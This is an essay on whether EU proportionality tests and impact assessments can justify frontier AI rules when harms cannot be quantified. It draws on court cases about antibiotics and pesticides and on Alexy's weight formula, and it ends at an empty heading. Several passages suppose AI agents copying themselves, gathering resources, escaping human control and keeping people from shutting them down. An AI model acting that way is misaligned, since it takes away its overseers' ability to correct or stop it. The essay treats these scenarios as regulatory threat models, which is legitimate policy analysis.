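# Can proportionality tests work when the harms of AI cannot be quantified?

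## What the tests ask and what is unknown about frontier AI

A court applying a proportionality test asks whether a public measure with a legitimate aim is suitable, necessary and balanced. An impact assessment is a government's analysis of the effects of a proposed rule and its alternatives. Both involve weighing the burdens of a rule against the harm it prevents, and both are easiest to use when someone can say how likely and how severe that harm would be.

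For the worst harms of frontier AI, such figures either don't exist or contradict one another. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models available. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that the frontier keeps moving and that only a handful of systems and developers are at it at any time. The dangers they list range from instructions for acquiring biological weapons to autonomous agents that copy themselves, gather resources and escape human control. They acknowledge that these risks are more speculative than the harms AI already causes. A government that still wants to regulate has to explain why it should impose a definite burden on companies to prevent harm that may never occur.

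### The steps of the proportionality test

Germany once banned sweets made of puffed rice, many of them shaped like Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The case reached the Federal Constitutional Court. The legal theorist Robert Alexy uses it in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* to illustrate one step of the proportionality test, but it can illustrate the other steps too.

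Before the test proper begins, the government has to name a legitimate aim. The European Commission's (2026) *Practical guide on how to fill in field 9* summarises how this works in EU law, though it isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The guide is for national governments, which must notify draft rules on products and IT services before adopting them. Legitimate aims include consumer protection, public health, public security and the fight against crime, but not purely economic interests or administrative convenience. The sweets ban easily meets this requirement.

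The next test is suitability, which requires the measure to contribute to its aim. A ban on puffed-rice rabbits passes because shoppers cannot mistake them for chocolate if they are not sold. Alexy notes that laws rarely fail this test, because most do at least something for their purpose. His example of a failure is a German rule that required applicants for a falconry licence to pass a shooting exam, which failed because the court did not see how shooting would make anyone a better falconer.

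The Commission's guide requires stricter evidence at this step. A government has to identify a specific risk and substantiate it, where appropriate by using the latest scientific data to establish how probable and how serious the harmful effects are. The government must also pursue its aim consistently, so a rule that covers one danger but not an equal one can be challenged.

The ban on puffed-rice sweets failed the necessity test, which requires that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. The court found that requiring manufacturers to label the sweets would be less burdensome and equally effective.

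A less restrictive measure rules out a ban at the necessity step only if it works equally well. If labels would have prevented only half of the mistakes, the ban would have passed the necessity test, because labels would have been less restrictive but also less effective. Whether preventing half is enough depends on the level of protection, meaning the amount of risk a public authority decides society should accept. With frontier AI, the less restrictive rule will often give up some safety, so necessity can't settle the matter and the argument moves on to balancing.

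The last step is balancing, also called proportionality in the strict sense, where the court asks whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit. Alexy's rule is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. If labels had been only half effective, the German court would have had to decide whether sparing shoppers an occasional disappointing purchase justified removing a whole product from the market. It probably did not. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) gives a more lenient EU version, in which a measure is balanced if its burden does not *clearly* outweigh its benefit, and regulators have some discretion where the judgment is complex and rests on case-by-case evidence.

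None of this strictly requires a number. The Commission accepts expert opinions and behavioural analyses alongside quantitative measurements. But the government carries the burden of proof and must show concretely that its measure is justified. An unquantified harm therefore weakens the government's case first, unless courts ease that burden when the science is unsettled, as EU courts sometimes do.

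### What an impact assessment contains

An impact assessment has a wider scope. According to the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), every assessment should answer two basic questions: what impacts the policy options would have and on whom, and how the options compare. Officials should assess significant impacts in words and, if possible, in numbers.

The European Commission reworked its assessment procedure in April 2026. Under *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), officials will start each assessment with a matrix of the economic, social and environmental impacts that matter most for the proposal, and concentrate on those. A quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, will review a wider range of assessments than before. Costs and benefits will remain central, and figures, data and statistics will play a prominent role "where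 available". That caveat is modest for most rules, but it could apply to most of the benefits of regulating frontier AI.

In exceptional emergencies, the responsible Commissioner can waive the usual standards, and officials then need to produce only a shorter document. It must define the problem, set out the approach and assess the key impacts, with a cost-benefit analysis and a check of consistency with climate goals. Officials may publish it up to three months after the Commission adopts the proposal. A critic writing on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional law, objects that the reform legitimises a growing practice of shortened assessments.

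That room for manoeuvre is the main difference between the two instruments. The proportionality test is a legal limit on power. A measure that fails it is unlawful, however popular, and the Commission tells national governments that they must work out their justification before adopting a measure. An impact assessment analyses a rule's effects, and legislators can still pass the rule if the assessment is unfavourable.

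In practice, a government that has to defend a rule in court will use its impact assessment as evidence, so a gap in the assessment can weaken its legal defence.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How serious such a gap is depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (dice) or from past statistics (house fires). He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. Knight wrote that a measurable uncertainty is so different from an unmeasurable one that it is in effect not an uncertainty at all.

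The distinction matters in practice because someone who faces many known risks can pool them, as insurers do, which makes the total loss fairly predictable. Even a single gamble can usually be pooled with the others a person takes in a lifetime. Knight allowed one exception, the decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. A harm that could end a civilisation looks like the same exception on a larger scale, and it could not be pooled even if its exact probability were known.

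The best-known examples come from John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He considered the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention uncertain, and wrote of them, "We simply do not know." Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and the weather was only moderately so. He also wrote that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. Impact assessments often use this kind of calculation.

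Knight's second category is too broad for regulators. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) divides it into deep and bounded uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, which he calls pure Knightian uncertainty, people can name the outcomes but cannot reliably assign any probabilities to them. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that such cases exist. Under bounded uncertainty, people know only that a probability or a benefit lies within a range. For example, they may know that the chance of a catastrophe is above 10% and below 20% but be unable to narrow it further. A probability between 1.99% and 2% is practically a risk, while one between 1% and 99% is close to deep uncertainty.

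Ignorance is worse than either, because people do not even know all the possible outcomes. Knight also allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

These categories describe what people know at a given time, so a problem can move from one to another. Sunstein observes that ignorance may become uncertainty, and uncertainty may become risk, as people learn more. He also explains that a probability may be unavailable because the event is new or unrepeatable, because the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can predict, or because there are too many relevant factors to identify in advance. All of these reasons plausibly apply to advanced AI. Sunstein asks his readers for the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next fifty years, offering 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as candidates, and doesn't expect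 anyone to have good grounds for choosing.

### Why a harm may lack a number

The most familiar gap is a missing probability, which can remain unknown even when testing is good, as it does for cyberattacks. In their 2026 case study, Mougan and colleagues consider a malicious actor who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. One inexpensive test points the model to code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails this test is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers get no such hints. More realistic tests give better evidence of what the model can do, but they don't give the probability that somebody will use it to cause serious damage, which also depends on who has access, what they want and how well the defenders do their work.

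In other cases, the size of the harm is unknown. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control, the result might be brief embarrassment for one company or the extinction that some people fear from AI. A regulator who knew the exact probability of an escape would still not know which of these outcomes to put in the assessment. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of the most advanced models to evaluate systemic risks, but Mougan and colleagues, writing in February 2026, expect estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm to change over a model's life cycle.

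Some harms could not be quantified even if everyone agreed on the facts. Schuett and colleagues reported in 2024 that authoritarian governments had used frontier models to produce content supporting false narratives, with the aim of undermining elections. If researchers could establish exactly how many voters such a campaign had misled, an official would still have no agreed way to weigh that loss of democratic control against a software company's compliance costs. The Commission's 2026 guide lists freedom of expression and press diversity as legitimate interests alongside road safety, but a loss of press diversity has no unit comparable to a count of road deaths.

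These problems have different remedies. Better tests, incident records and forecasts might in time supply a probability or narrow the range of possible damage. More data will not settle how to weigh votes against euros, because that takes a judgment about what matters, and people with the same evidence can disagree about it. A single harm can raise all of these problems. For a successful AI-assisted attack on an election system, it would be hard to estimate the probability, the extent of the damage and its value in money.

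### The rules at issue

Governments have a range of rules to choose from. In rough order from the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

1. Disclosure. Developers publish information about their models and safety practices, or hand it to an authority.
2. Incident reporting. Developers tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong.
3. Model testing. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and other risks.
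4. Safeguards triggered by capability. Once a model can do some specified dangerous thing, its developer must add protections, such as tighter security for the model's weights (the learned parameters that anyone would need in order to run a copy).
5. Licensing. Developers need an authority's permission before they train or release a model.
6. A halt. An authority forbids further development or release, for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition.

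EU law already requires some of the items in the middle of this list. Under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents.

The order is rough because each rule's burden depends so much on its details. A strict version of rule 3 could easily be more burdensome than a mild version of rule 5. A testing duty might mean a batch of multiple-choice questions or long runs on realistic systems, with access to sensitive parts of the model. Mougan and colleagues add that the same duty weighs more on a small provider than on a large one.

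A legislature can require AI systems to be "safe and secure" and leave the means open, or it can prescribe the exact protocol for a test. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules over time, partly because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still new. Broad principles also make the assessor's job harder, since nobody can estimate what a duty will cost before knowing what it requires.

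### A decision table

Methods for choosing among such rules are easier to compare when they start from the same inputs. The table below gives payoffs for three options in two possible futures, in arbitrary units where higher is better.

| Option | Payoff if AI proves benign | Payoff if AI proves catastrophic |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | 1000 | −1000 |
| Testing duty | 990 | −400 |
| Strict licensing | 500 | −300 |

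These numbers are invented only to show how the methods differ. They are not estimates of anything about real AI systems or laws.

In the table, the testing duty leads to a loss 10 units larger than with no rule if AI turns out benign, and 600 units smaller if it turns out catastrophic. Compared with the testing duty, strict licensing increases the loss by 490 units in the benign case and reduces it by 100 in the catastrophic one. Every option leads to some loss in the catastrophic case.

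The table represents deep uncertainty because it includes no probabilities. It still understates the difficulty, since it assumes that someone has listed every relevant future, worked out the size of each loss and expressed lives, freedoms and profits in a single unit.

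## How EU courts review rules made under scientific uncertainty

EU courts regularly review rules whose benefits can't be quantified. The judges look at the evidence the authority had, the procedure it followed, and whether it made a manifest error, meaning a plain mistake and not just a judgment the court would have made differently. On this view, the proportionality test works without numbers because the court only has to decide whether the authority had good enough grounds for acting, which it can do without measuring the harm or estimating how likely it is.

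The main cases are about farming, but they are useful for thinking about AI because they concern products that companies were already selling when worrying results came in, and experts disagreed about what those results meant.

### An antibiotic in animal feed

Farmers in the EU used to mix small doses of antibiotics into animal feed to make pigs, chickens and calves grow faster on less food. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which farmers had used for over thirty years. By 1998, only Pfizer produced it. Doctors did not prescribe virginiamycin, but it belongs to the same family as two human medicines, pristinamycin and Synercid, which hospitals might one day need as a last resort against infections that resist other drugs. The worry was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, and that the related medicines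 would then stop working.

Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed in January 1998. Its state veterinary laboratory had found a resistance gene in bacteria from animals, and the same gene had turned up in bacteria that infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory admitted that there was no serious risk to public health yet, because Danish doctors weren't using antibiotics of this type.

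The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice, and the committee disagreed with Denmark. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the committee's view that a full risk assessment was impossible without "quantitative evidence" of how much resistance passes from livestock. The committee was confident that no harm would occur in the time such an assessment would take, and it expected monitoring to catch any significant rise in resistance. Denmark responded with a new experiment, in which a resistance gene passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The committee replied in one sentence that the experiment added no new information.

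In December 1998 the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway. It told the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000 in light of new research. Pfizer sued, and the Court of First Instance (now the General Court, below the Court of Justice) ruled in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002). Both sides accepted that, when the Council acted, scientists had not proved that resistance to virginiamycin's family of drugs passed from animals to people.

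Pfizer lost even though there was no proof of harm and the EU's own advisers had asked for numbers that did not exist. The court held that an authority acting as a precaution doesn't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it is. If it had to wait for such evidence, it could act only after the damage was done, and the precautionary principle would be pointless.

But the judges also held that an authority may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture. Nor may it insist on zero risk. Scientists can never prove that a feed additive is completely harmless, so a zero-risk rule would ban every additive on the market.

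The Council's evidence met this minimum. It included three studies that pointed to a link, and several public bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended ending such uses of antibiotics, either immediately or gradually. The committee's disagreement did not invalidate the ban. The court observed that scientific advisers have no democratic legitimacy, so they advise and the political institutions decide. An institution that departs from its advisers' opinion must explain why, and as Segnana reports, its reasons must be at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The court was satisfied that the Council had taken the opinion seriously, because the Council had relied on parts of the committee's analysis.

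The judges then applied the proportionality test. On suitability, Pfizer argued that the ban would backfire because animals would fall ill more often and need more antibiotics as treatment. The court looked at Sweden, which had stopped using antibiotics as growth promoters in 1986. Productivity there had recovered except in pig farming, where it stayed 2% lower. Reported income losses were 74 million kronor for pig farmers and 12 million for poultry farmers, and countries with more intensive farming would probably suffer more. The court had figures for some of the costs of a ban but none for its benefits when it concluded that the ban was not "manifestly inappropriate".

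On necessity, Pfizer argued that the Council should have waited for research already under way, as the United States and Australia had done. Otherwise, Pfizer said, the Council could have had vets control the doses, lowered the age limit for treated animals or phased the product out. The court answered that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, so it might persist long after farmers stopped using the drug. It added that Pfizer had not shown that any of its alternatives would protect human health. On the other countries' decision to wait, the court said that societies may differ in how much risk they accept.

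The court spent only a few paragraphs on balancing. Pfizer had lost its sales and its investment, and it said many people had lost their jobs. The judges replied that protecting human health can justify even substantial losses for particular businesses.

Irreversibility was probably the main reason the ban was upheld. It countered the arguments for waiting and for milder measures, without requiring an estimate of how likely the harm was. It also helped that the ban was provisional, since the Commission could have proposed allowing virginiamycin again if the research had cleared it.

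### Insecticides and bees

In 2013 the Commission restricted four insecticides to protect bees. Three of them, clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, are neonicotinoids. The fourth, fipronil, belongs to a different chemical family. The manufacturers challenged the restrictions. The General Court of the European Union ruled on all the challenges on the same day in May 2018 and summarised the results in *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). Bayer and Syngenta lost completely on the neonicotinoids, and the court rejected Syngenta's claim for at least €367.9 million in compensation. But BASF, which made fipronil, got most of the restrictions on its product annulled.

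In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union considered incomplete science on neonicotinoid pesticides. The European Food Safety Authority had examined three recent studies of harm to bees, noted that the experiments used higher concentrations than bees would normally meet in nectar, and asked for more research. A few months later, in January 2013, it finished a broader assessment that identified high acute risks to bees from dust at sowing time and from residues in nectar and pollen, but also listed many gaps in the data. The judges thought this evidence was enough, especially since the EU had recently tightened its approval criteria and now required that a pesticide have no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of bee colonies.

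BASF won because the Commission had restricted fipronil without first comparing the consequences of acting with those of not acting, not because the evidence against the product was too weak. The General Court of the European Union treated this omission as a breach of the precautionary principle itself. An authority that relies on the principle to act must therefore also make this comparison.

The duty to make this comparison is light, though. For the neonicotinoids, the Commission made it in an internal note to the responsible Commissioner. An annex gave the main results of an industry study on how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment. In the annex, the Commission admitted that it had no complete overview of the alternative products. It also mentioned a coming debate in the European Parliament and the environmental groups that wanted a total ban. The judges accepted the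 comparison despite Bayer's complaint that the Commission had reduced the industry's assessment to four bullet points.

### What the Bayer appeal added

Bayer appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). The company argued that the Food Safety Authority had worked too fast and that the Commission should have waited for a comprehensive risk assessment. The lower court had conceded that more time would probably have produced a better assessment, and that an early deadline might lead the Commission to guard against some risks that did not exist. The Court of Justice still found no error. It held that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, since the principle exists for situations in which the science is uncertain. It also held that an authority does not have to wait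 merely because ongoing studies might change what is known.

The court took its statement of the precautionary principle from Blaise, a 2019 judgment on the same pesticide regulation. Under the principle, an authority may restrict a product when studies are inconclusive but real harm is likely if the risk materialises. *Fact or Fiction*, an article on Blaise, explains that the issue in that case was instead whether the regulation itself complied with the principle. The principle can therefore be used to challenge a rule as too lax as well as to defend a strict one. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats it as an inner limit on the institutions' discretion.

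The appeal also clarified who has to prove what. The Commission must bring solid and convincing evidence that raises a reasonable doubt about whether a pesticide still meets the approval criteria. The manufacturer then has to show that it does. This division of the burden would not carry over automatically to AI, because it depends on a regulation under which a pesticide needs approval before anyone may sell it and the first company to apply has to demonstrate that it is safe. An AI licensing law could put the same burden on developers, but a law that only requires testing or incident reports might not.

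The lower court had said that costs and benefits usually cannot be calculated precisely, because an authority that knew all the consequences would not need precaution. In its view, the Commission only had to inform itself of the likely effects, good and bad, and take them into account. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the Commission could decide the form and depth of this exercise, and noted that the pesticide regulation expressly requires only an assessment of the risks. It did not decide whether the Commission has a separate duty to compare the effects of acting and not acting, because Bayer would have lost either way. The fipronil ruling rests on that duty, so that ruling is not settled law.

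### The Commission's own conditions

The lower court found the duty to compare in a communication on the precautionary principle that the Commission published in February 2000. Under this document, an authority that decides to act as a precaution should:

1. keep the measure proportionate to the chosen level of protection;
2. treat comparable situations alike;
3. stay consistent with similar measures it has already taken;
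4. examine the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
5. review the measure when new scientific data appear;
6. settle who is responsible for producing the evidence that a fuller risk assessment would need.

The communication isn't legislation, but under the Pfizer judgment, courts can hold an institution to guidelines it has published for itself. The examination of costs and benefits should include an economic analysis, though an authority may put health or the environment ahead of economic considerations.

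For frontier AI, the last two conditions may matter most. A testing duty requires developers to produce some of the missing evidence, and a review clause requires the regulator to reconsider the rule in light of it. A permanent rule with no provision for collecting evidence would be much harder to defend as a precaution, because the regulator could never find out whether it had been wrong.

### Laws without an impact assessment

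The Commission restricted the pesticides under an existing law. A new duty on AI developers would more likely come from the EU legislature (the Parliament and the Council), and courts give the legislature more discretion than they give the Commission.

The leading case concerns a 2017 directive that tightened the EU's rules on buying and possessing firearms. The Commission had promised, in an agreement between the EU institutions, to carry out impact assessments, but according to EU Law Analysis (2020), it had no time for a careful one and relied on an earlier evaluation. The Czech Republic argued that the directive was therefore disproportionate, and lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union*, 2019).

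The court held that the agreement did not create a binding duty. According to eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Public Security Measure within EU Competence*, the legislature only needs enough information to assess whether its measure is proportionate, and in this case it had numerous analyses and recommendations that covered the Czech objections. Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the court, had given fuller reasons, and Courthouse News quotes her warning that a strict duty would make it impossible to legislate even when the need was clearly urgent.

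So the legislature may act without an impact assessment, as long as it has other information to rely on. The Commission doesn't need a formal report either, so the requirements for the two are closer than the fipronil ruling suggests. In that case, the Commission failed to consider the consequences at all. If the Parliament and the Council voted for an emergency halt to frontier AI development, the lack of an impact assessment would not invalidate the halt so long as they had serious evidence in front of them. If the Commission ordered a similar halt under its existing powers, it would be wise to write down what the halt would cost and what might happen without it.

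### Necessity depends on the level of protection

In both Pfizer and Bayer, the judges left it to political institutions to decide how much risk society should accept. That decision has a large effect on necessity, as the invented payoffs in the decision table illustrate. A testing duty limits the loss to 400 units in a catastrophe and results in a loss of 10 if AI proves benign. Under strict licensing, those losses are 300 and 500.

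Suppose the legislature decides that society can tolerate a loss of 400 in the catastrophic case. The testing duty achieves this level of protection with little burden, so licensing fails the necessity test. If the legislature will tolerate a loss of only 300, the testing duty is no longer enough, and licensing becomes necessary because it is the least burdensome option that achieves the aim. The evidence about AI and the available options are the same in both cases, but the slightly stricter level of protection raises the burden of the lawful rule from 10 units to 500.

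If the legislature would tolerate only 200, none of the three options would be enough, and it would need a stricter measure, such as a halt. If it set no tolerable level and aimed to make the loss as small as possible, the testing duty could never rule out licensing, because testing would never work as well. This aim is close to maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. The necessity test therefore constrains a government only when the government has said how much protection is enough.

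A government that wants licensing can exploit this by announcing that it tolerates a loss of at most 300, then presenting licensing as the only option. Courts won't accept zero risk as the standard, and they can ask whether the authority tolerates greater dangers elsewhere, since the Commission's conditions require consistency. They can also find a rule excessive at the balancing stage, where the authority would have to defend increasing the loss by 490 units in the benign case to reduce it by 100 in the catastrophic one.

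A real legislature wouldn't have these payoffs. The Pfizer court described the unacceptable level of risk by both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. For frontier AI, the legislature can't state a probability that anyone could check, but it could define the level by what a model can do. For instance, it could ban the release of any model that gives an untrained person working instructions for a biological weapon. A regulator could test whether a model does this without knowing how often people would try to use it for that purpose.

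### Is the review too deferential?

EU courts defer so much to the authority that makes a rule that it's fair to ask whether any rule could fail the proportionality test. The authority chooses the level of protection, which largely determines whether the rule counts as necessary. Courts review its handling of complex facts only for manifest errors, and a company that proposes a milder rule has to show that the milder rule would work.

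The EU courts can relax even the procedural safeguards. In Pfizer, the court said that the Council should normally have had a proper scientific opinion on the rat experiment. The committee's one-sentence reply didn't count, and neither did a discussion among national officials, who were not independent and did not publish their analysis. The court excused the gap as exceptional because the institutions already knew enough to interpret the experiment. Segnana describes a companion case in which Alpharma, the manufacturer of another banned antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, also lost, although the Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug at all. The court allowed the Commission to rely on the committee's opinions about the other drugs and on general reports about resistance.

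The fipronil annulment is the best answer to the objection that the test is empty, because it shows that an authority can fail the test. The court struck down the rules, despite their legitimate aim and the scientific concern behind them, because the Commission had not done the comparison.

Still, the annulment was less significant than it sounds. The Commission could have avoided it with something like the short annex in the neonicotinoid file. It also had little practical effect. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reported that growers would notice no difference, because BASF had already decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment. A separate ban on selling fipronil-treated seeds remained in force because BASF did not sell such seeds and so could not challenge it.

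Courts using deferential review can readily catch an authority that hasn't looked at the evidence or has ignored the costs. They are much less able to correct an authority that looks at both and then strikes a poor balance. To do that, a court needs some way to weigh an uncertain harm against a definite burden, which Alexy's weight formula is meant to provide.

### More than conjecture about frontier AI

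A regulator defending an AI rule as a precaution would have to show that the danger is more than conjecture. Pfizer gives a fairly concrete example. The Council knew of a mechanism by which the harm could happen, and an experiment had demonstrated one step of it. Outside the laboratory, the same gene had been found in animals and in hospital patients. The Council did not know how often resistance passed to people.

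Evidence about AI-assisted cyberattacks could plausibly meet that standard. If a model finds previously unknown flaws in realistic software, this shows that an important step in such an attack is possible. Documented attacks by people using such models would show that the danger exists outside the laboratory. Mougan and colleagues regard it as weak evidence when a model passes a test with a planted flaw, and such a test would probably not be enough alone.

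Loss of control is a harder case because a model would have to copy itself, acquire resources and keep people from shutting it down, and the regulator would need evidence for each step. Experiments in which models did some of these things would resemble the rat study. A purely theoretical argument that advanced AI will seek power would probably count as conjecture, however careful the reasoning, because nobody would have tested it.

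The neonicotinoid litigation shows when a regulator may restrict a use that has not been assessed. The Food Safety Authority had assessed only seed treatments and granules, but the Commission also restricted spraying on leaves. The lower court allowed this only if the Commission could reasonably assume that spraying posed similar risks. The judges rejected one explanation of how it could, that the insecticide moves down through the plant from the leaves, because the studies on both sides were too weak. They accepted another, that spray falls on the soil and the roots take it up. An AI regulator that had tested one model and wanted to restrict its successor would likewise need a specific reason to expect the same danger, such as evidence that the successor has the same hazardous skills, and the successor's larger size would not be enough.

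The court also accepted rough evidence about misuse. Nobody had established how many amateur gardeners used these insecticides wrongly. Bayer said about 80% of people always or mostly read pesticide labels, but the figure in the survey it relied on was 66%, and the other 34% read them only sometimes or never. Given how toxic the products are to bees, the judges accepted that amateurs were more likely than professionals to ignore the instructions, and upheld a ban on amateur use. By the same reasoning, a regulator might justify stricter rules for AI models that anyone can download than for those on a monitored service, without knowing what share of users are malicious.

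The bee evidence was stronger in one respect than the evidence on AI. Both sides agreed that the deaths of individual bees were linked to the risk to a colony, although nobody knew how many had to die before the colony was in danger. People still dispute how well test results for frontier models predict real-world harm, so a company could challenge the link between the two.

It could also challenge the source of the evidence. In Pfizer, the court required scientific advice to be excellent, independent and transparent. Much of what regulators know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. A regulator can use this information, as the EU institutions used material from Denmark and from Pfizer, but it would be safer to have independent experts examine it and publish their reasoning.

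The precautionary principle may not cover every harm from AI. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, note that it began in environmental law and now extends to public health and consumer safety. An AI-designed pathogen would fall within those areas, but a disinformation campaign might not. A government that wanted to restrict models to protect elections might therefore have to meet a more ordinary standard of proof.

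Authorities need scientific evidence of a risk, however severe the possible harm. In Pfizer, the court allowed them to consider how serious, lasting and irreversible a harm would be when deciding how much risk is acceptable. An authority could therefore refuse to accept even a very small probability of human extinction, but it would still need scientific grounds for believing that the AI model in question could contribute to extinction.

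## Weighing an uncertain harm against a certain burden

An AI developer that must test each model for a month before release can estimate the cost of the delay fairly exactly. The legislature that ordered the tests may have no idea whether they will prevent any harm. Alexy's rule for balancing holds that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important the other must be, but it does not specify how a judge should treat this difference in certainty. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) adds a second rule to address it and combines the two in a formula.

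### Two laws and a formula

Alexy calls the rule about damage and importance the Substantive Law of Balancing. Under his Epistemic Law of Balancing, the more heavily a measure interferes with a constitutional right, the more certain its premises must be. By this law, a halt to AI development needs firmer evidence than a duty to report incidents does.

The weight formula compares the right that a rule restricts (marked 1) with the interest that the rule protects (marked 2):

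Relative weight of the restricted right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

- **I is the intensity of interference.** For the restricted right, it's how badly the rule damages that right. For the protected interest, it's how badly that interest would suffer if the state did not adopt the rule. A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4.
- **W is the abstract weight**, meaning how important the principle is regardless of the case. It uses the same scale. Many constitutional principles weigh the same, and W then cancels out, but Alexy gives life a higher abstract weight than general freedom of action.
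- **R is the reliability of the premises** about what the rule will do to each side. Reliable premises score 1, plausible ones 1/2, and premises that are merely not evidently false 1/4.

If the result is above 1, the restricted right prevails and the rule is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, the rule stands.

Alexy bases the grades on how judges already argue. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with producers' freedom to pursue their trade, whereas a total ban would be a serious one. The health risks of smoking were grave and well established, so the producers' freedom had a relative weight of only 1/4, and the court called the outcome "obvious".

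### A grave harm with weak evidence

Suppose a legislature imposes a duty on AI developers to prevent a catastrophe, and the two principles have equal abstract weight. The harm is serious (4), but its premises are at most "not evidently false" (1/4), so it scores 4 × 1/4 = 1. The burden on developers is certain, so its score is not discounted. A light burden (1) ties with the harm, while a moderate burden (2) outweighs it and the duty fails the test.

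The table gives the relative weight of the developers' right for each combination of burden and evidence, always against a serious harm.

| Evidence for the harm | Light burden (1) | Moderate burden (2) | Serious burden (4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reliable (1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 (tie) |
| Plausible (1/2) | 1/2 | 1 (tie) | 2 |
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 1 (tie) | 2 | 4 |

If disclosure is a light burden, a duty to test is a moderate one and licensing is a serious one, the results look quite sensible. A government could defend disclosure on weak evidence, but would need plausible evidence to require testing and reliable evidence to require licensing.

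Each of those defences relies on a tie, so it matters who decides when one occurs. In *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the legal scholar Martin Borowski gives the example of a limit on nitrogen oxides from brown coal power plants. He supposes that the limit interferes with the operators' business freedom exactly as much as the remaining pollution harms the environment. The constitution then requires neither a stricter limit nor a looser one, so parliament may choose, and the constitutional court must accept parliament's choice.

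In a tie over an AI rule, developers could not have the rule struck down, and citizens who feared a catastrophe could not force parliament to adopt it. Borowski points out that giving the government the benefit of the doubt is a substantive choice that the structure of balancing does not require. A legal system could instead require a rule's benefit to outweigh its burden. Developers would then win every tie in the table, and even reliable evidence of a grave harm would not justify licensing.

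Abstract weights can change these results. If life ranks one step above commercial freedom, the value on the harm side doubles, and a grave harm supported by the weakest admissible evidence ties with a moderate burden. The outcome therefore depends heavily on a ranking that judges make before they look at any evidence about AI.

### Extinction on a three-step scale

Human extinction and an accident that kills a thousand people both count as serious and score 4, because the scale has no higher grade. If the abstract weights are equal and the evidence is merely not evidently false, a moderate burden would therefore defeat a rule against either.

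Alexy allows for a finer scale with nine grades, from "light-light" to "serious-serious", whose scores double at each step from 1 to 256. He prefers doubling to equal steps because he thinks the power of a right grows disproportionately as the interference gets worse. His extreme example is life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street. Freedom then has a relative weight of 256, whereas subtracting grades on a scale from 1 to 9 would give a difference of only 8.

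The nine grades do separate extinction from lesser disasters. If the accident belongs at the bottom of the serious range, it scores 64 and extinction scores 256, only four times as much, although extinction would kill about eight million times as many people. Borowski notes that the reliability scale would also have nine grades, down to 1/256. Extinction supported by evidence of the lowest grade would again score 1, the same as the most trivial burden on the scale.

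Alexy thinks adding still more grades wouldn't help much. Judges have to understand the grades they assign in order to justify them, and he asks what anyone could mean by "seriously slightly moderate". This is a fair point about courts, since a judge who can't reliably tell a moderate interference from a serious one shouldn't assign it a score of 3.7. The drawback is that once a harm reaches the top of the scale, a court can't let any further increase in its size make up for weak evidence, as expected-value calculations do.

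The formula also has no separate variable for probability, since R measures how reliable the premises are. The claim that a model will cause a pandemic may be poorly supported, but with much better tests than anyone has now, the claim that it has a one in a thousand chance of causing one might be well supported. A judge could give the second claim a high R and still have to decide where to account for the low probability. The judge could lower the intensity of the harm to reflect it, but that would understate how severe a pandemic would be.

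### Do harms and burdens share a measure?

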